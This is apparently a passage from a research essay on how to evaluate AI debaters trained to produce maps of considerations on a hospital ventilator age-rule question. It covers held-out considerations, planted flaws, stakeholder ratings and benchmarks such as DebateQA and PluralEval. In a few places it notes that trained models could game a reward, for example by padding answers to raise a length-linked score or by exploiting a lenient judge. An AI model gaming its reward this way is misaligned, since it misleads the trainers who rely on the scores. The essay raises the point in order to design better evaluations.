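The rewards won't reveal a mistake that the debaters and the critic share, so a trainer needs another measure of success. Most debate research uses judge accuracy. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines it as how often a judge picks the correct answer after a debate between two identical copies of a debater. This measure works for reading-comprehension questions, which come with an answer key, but not for the ventilator question, which has none.

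Carro and colleagues had this problem because their questions were subjective, and they acknowledged that their design couldn't evaluate the judge's accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) avoided it by using claims about COVID-19, which people dispute but evidence can settle. Debate made human judges more accurate than a single adviser did, even judges who started with strong beliefs. That result helps with the factual entries on a map, but not with a question like what counts as a fair share of life.

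Without an answer key, a trainer can still test whether a map includes points not specified in the reward, whether it includes bad arguments, whether people find their own views in it, and whether readers learn anything from it.

### Hold some considerations back

The trainer hides part of the reference set from the reward, then checks how much of the hidden part appears on the maps. In the ventilator example, the reward might cover five rows of our table and leave out discrimination law, trust in hospitals and dependants.

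Suppose the untrained model covers half of the visible considerations and half of the hidden ones. After training, it covers 90% of the visible ones and 60% of the hidden ones. Hidden coverage rose a quarter as much as visible coverage, so most of the improvement was limited to the considerations that were rewarded. If hidden coverage had fallen to 40%, the rewarded points would have replaced other good ones.

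The trainer should measure this on new questions, because a model can memorise the list for an old one. Even on a new question, the model may mention discrimination law only because other training questions rewarded legal points. A harder version of the test hides every legal consideration on every question. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend controlling for overlap between related survey sources when holding data back. Similarly, this test would be too easy if a list had equal rights in the visible part and dignity in the hidden part, because the two overlap.

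No map will recover every hidden consideration, so the trainer needs a realistic ceiling to judge it against. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* compares how well models cover human answers with how well other people cover them, and the models fall well short. A trainer could similarly ask a second panel to list considerations. If the panel names 65% of the hidden ones, a map that recovers 60% does nearly as well as people.

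The main weakness of this test is that someone had already thought of every consideration it hides. Points that nobody listed, like treatment time, may be harder to find. The test would be closer to the real problem if it hid the considerations that only one of several list-makers named.

### Plant some flaws

A map can have high coverage and still contain false entries. To test for this, an experimenter can insert bad arguments into one debater's turns and see whether they reach the final map unchallenged. Some would be false, such as a wrong survival figure, and others would be strawmen, such as "old people don't matter" in place of the argument from years of life. The experimenter can also plant flaws in finished maps to test an omission critic that can challenge claims.

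The score has to include false alarms, since a critic that attacks everything will find every flaw. Suppose there are 20 planted flaws and 60 sound entries:

| | Flaws found | Sound entries attacked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 18 (90%) | 30 (50%) | 40 points |
| Critic B | 14 (70%) | 6 (10%) | 60 points |

Critic B misses more flaws, but a committee could take its objections seriously.

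Planted flaws may be easier to spot than the ones debaters learn to produce, especially if they differ in style from the text around them. Collecting real strawmen from training debates would help. An experimenter can also hide one error in a 20-step argument to test debaters on the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano. The method is least reliable for value judgments, where the experimenter may mistake an unfamiliar view for a bad argument. Somebody who holds the view should confirm that a planted strawman misstates it.

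### Ask the people who hold each view

The trainer recruits supporters and opponents of an age rule and asks them to write down their best case before they see any maps. They then read maps from several training schemes in random order, without knowing which scheme produced each one. They rate from 1 to 5 how fully each map includes their best case and how fairly it puts it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' survey is a precedent, since it asked people how well an answer represented them. The score should be the lowest average rating from any group, so that a map that neglects one side scores low.

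Raters should judge a map's clarity separately, because a map could state a position clearly and still make its best argument hard to find. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 judges from university debate teams rated human and AI debates without knowing the source. GPT-5.4 scored highest for making its values clear, with 6.01 out of 7, but human debates scored highest for staying focused on a central value. In direct comparisons on focus that included a human debate, the judges chose the human debate 74% of the time.

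The judges also rated the human debates much more human-like than any of the AI ones (6.42 against 5.09 for the closest), so hiding the source only partly worked. Maps should all have the same length and format, or raters may learn to recognise a training scheme from its maps.

People don't always know the best case for their own view, and they may prefer a flattering map. Rare views are also a practical problem, because if only three people hold a position, one of them changing a rating from 5 to 2 moves the group's average by a full point.

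### Ask readers for the other side's best argument

People can read a map that passes all these checks and still learn nothing from it. To measure learning, the trainer asks people where they stand on an age rule, then gives each person one map. A week later, without the map, they write the strongest argument they can against their own view. People who hold the opposing view grade these arguments without knowing which map the writer read. A control group reads something unrelated, which shows how much people already knew.

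The test needs about 175 readers for each kind of map to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two kinds. The grades will also partly reflect memory and writing skill, though random assignment should balance those between the groups.

A bigger limitation is that people write only one argument, so a reader who remembers only the argument about equal worth could get full marks. A debate for a verdict, which follows one line of argument closely, might therefore do better than a map of eight considerations. That would be a real point in its favour, because a complete map that nobody remembers isn't much use to the committee.

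### Three benchmarks that could help

A trainer could borrow questions and lists from existing work. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how fully an answer covers a debatable question. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell opinions apart. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, which compares answers with Reddit discussions.

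| Benchmark | Size | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebateQA | 2,941 questions | Compares an answer with several partial answers, each from one point of view | Models usually recognise a dispute but vary widely in how much of it they cover |
| PERSPECTRA | 3,810 arguments for 762 opinions on 100 topics | Asks models to count opinions, match arguments to them and identify the dominant side | People have higher exact accuracy than all 12 models on each task |
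| PluralEval | About 1,200 Reddit threads | Checks how many of the distinct opinions in the comments an answer covers | Models cover fewer views when the user reveals a belief |

DebateQA scores coverage with perplexity. A small model reads the answer, and the evaluator calculates how probable each partial answer would be if the small model tried to restate what it had read. For a partial answer of *N* tokens *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ with *n* = *N*, the perplexity is

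exp(−(log *P*(*y*₁) + … + log *P*(*y*ₙ)) / *N*),

where each probability also depends on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Lower is better. GPT-4o had the best score, 3.07, and Qwen2 0.5B the worst, 6.56.

Xu and colleagues report that the score agrees well with human rankings (a correlation of 0.825 with one small model as the evaluator). But ranking the 12 models by the average length of their answers gives almost the same order as ranking them by this score (a rank correlation of about 0.97). GPT-4o's answers averaged 434 tokens and Qwen2 0.5B's only 72. Longer answers have room for more views, but a debater trained on this score would have an incentive to pad its answers, so a trainer should only compare maps of equal length.

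The reference views also come from websites with domains such as .gov and .edu, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably skews them towards mainstream positions. Many of the questions are about facts, such as whether birth order affects personality.

PERSPECTRA is more useful for checking the judge than for checking the debaters. Nie and colleagues took opinions from Kialo, a website that organises debates into arguments for and against, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in five ways using Reddit comments. Each task had 500 examples. The best model counted the distinct opinions in a paragraph correctly 36.2% of the time, compared with 44% for people. On average, GPT-4o mini's counts were slightly closer to the correct number than people's, so the human lead depends on requiring an exact answer.

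On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the models' answers were too high, often because the models counted a rewording as a new opinion. A judge that made this mistake would give novelty rewards for paraphrases. Models also struggled with concessions. "An age rule would save years of life, but it treats older patients as worth less" argues against the rule, but a judge could easily put it on the map as an argument in favor. The models in these tests are well behind current ones, so a trainer should rerun the tasks on the judge they plan to use.

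PluralEval has the most natural reference set, but its matching is loose. In a discussion with the paper's reviewers, Mundada and colleagues reported that their model agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs of answers and opinions, split evenly between matches and non-matches. In most of its errors, the model accepted opinions that were related but subtly different. If all 20 errors were of this kind, the share of accepted matches that were wrong would be about 29% if the human labels were evenly split, or 40% if the model's were.

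Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons, because the matcher is equally lenient with every model. That's reasonable for models that weren't trained against the matcher. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that training can exploit a weak judge, so a trainer needs to test with a separate matcher and have people check a sample of its decisions.

A reviewer also asked whether higher PluralEval scores match what people see as a fair range of views. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would need to know every view in the crowd to judge this. Asking each rater only about their own position avoids this problem.

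In one of their experiments, GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a biased belief. A trainer could check for a similar effect by running each debate again after telling the debaters that the committee's chair supports an age rule, and seeing whether the arguments against the rule disappear.

### A proposed experiment

In this proposed test, the numbers are only illustrative. The trainer uses four different rewards to train separate copies of the same model. One reward is based on a verdict and another on coverage and novelty. The other two add either rebuttals or an omission critic to coverage and novelty. For comparison, an untrained copy works alone with the same amount of computation. Each training scheme should have at least three runs, since a single run can mislead.

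Not all of these produce a map, so another untrained model should turn every transcript into one of at most 400 words. It should quote the passage that supports each entry so that it can't add points of its own. It should do the same with the untrained copy's notes.

The untrained copy also needs a good prompt. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for a comprehensive answer, its score on a sample of questions improved from 3.91 to 2.13 (lower is better). That gain was larger than the gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o with the basic prompt. If a debate uses 5,000 tokens, the untrained copy should also get 5,000 to draft several maps, compare them and merge them.

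Counting the computation used in training makes the comparison tougher for the trained model. If training uses as much computation as 2 million debates and the model then answers a million questions with one debate each, the untrained model could use three debates' worth of computation on each question. The trainer should report the comparison both with and without training computation.

With 100 test questions and three hidden considerations for each, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in hidden coverage, assuming the considerations are independent. Models will probably learn at different speeds under different training schemes, so the trainer should compare the schemes throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* tracks the training reward for a similar reason, to check that an apparent remedy for reward hacking isn't just slowing the model's learning.

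The trainer should write down in advance what would count as failure:

| Reward | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Its debaters expose no more planted flaws than those trained for coverage and novelty, or one side's supporters rate its maps much lower than the other side's do |
| Coverage and novelty | Visible coverage rises but hidden coverage doesn't, or people find their best case no more often than on the untrained model's maps |
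| Coverage and novelty plus rebuttals | Its debaters expose no more planted flaws than those trained without rebuttals, or do so only by attacking more sound entries |
| Coverage and novelty plus omission critic | Its maps recover no more hidden considerations than those from coverage and novelty alone |
| Any of these | The untrained model does as well on all four tests |

The trainer shouldn't combine the four tests into one score, because an average could hide a choice the hospital has to make. Suppose verdict training produced the narrowest maps but its readers gave the best account of the other side. The hospital would then have to choose between a complete record and one that readers remember better.

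Debaters trained against the omission critic might do better because an opponent was looking for gaps, or only because the critic's suggestions made the list of rewarded considerations longer. To find out which, the trainer could add every omission the judge accepted to the reference set and train another copy on coverage and novelty with the longer list. If that copy recovered just as many hidden considerations, the trainer could use the critic to extend the list and wouldn't need to train debaters against it.
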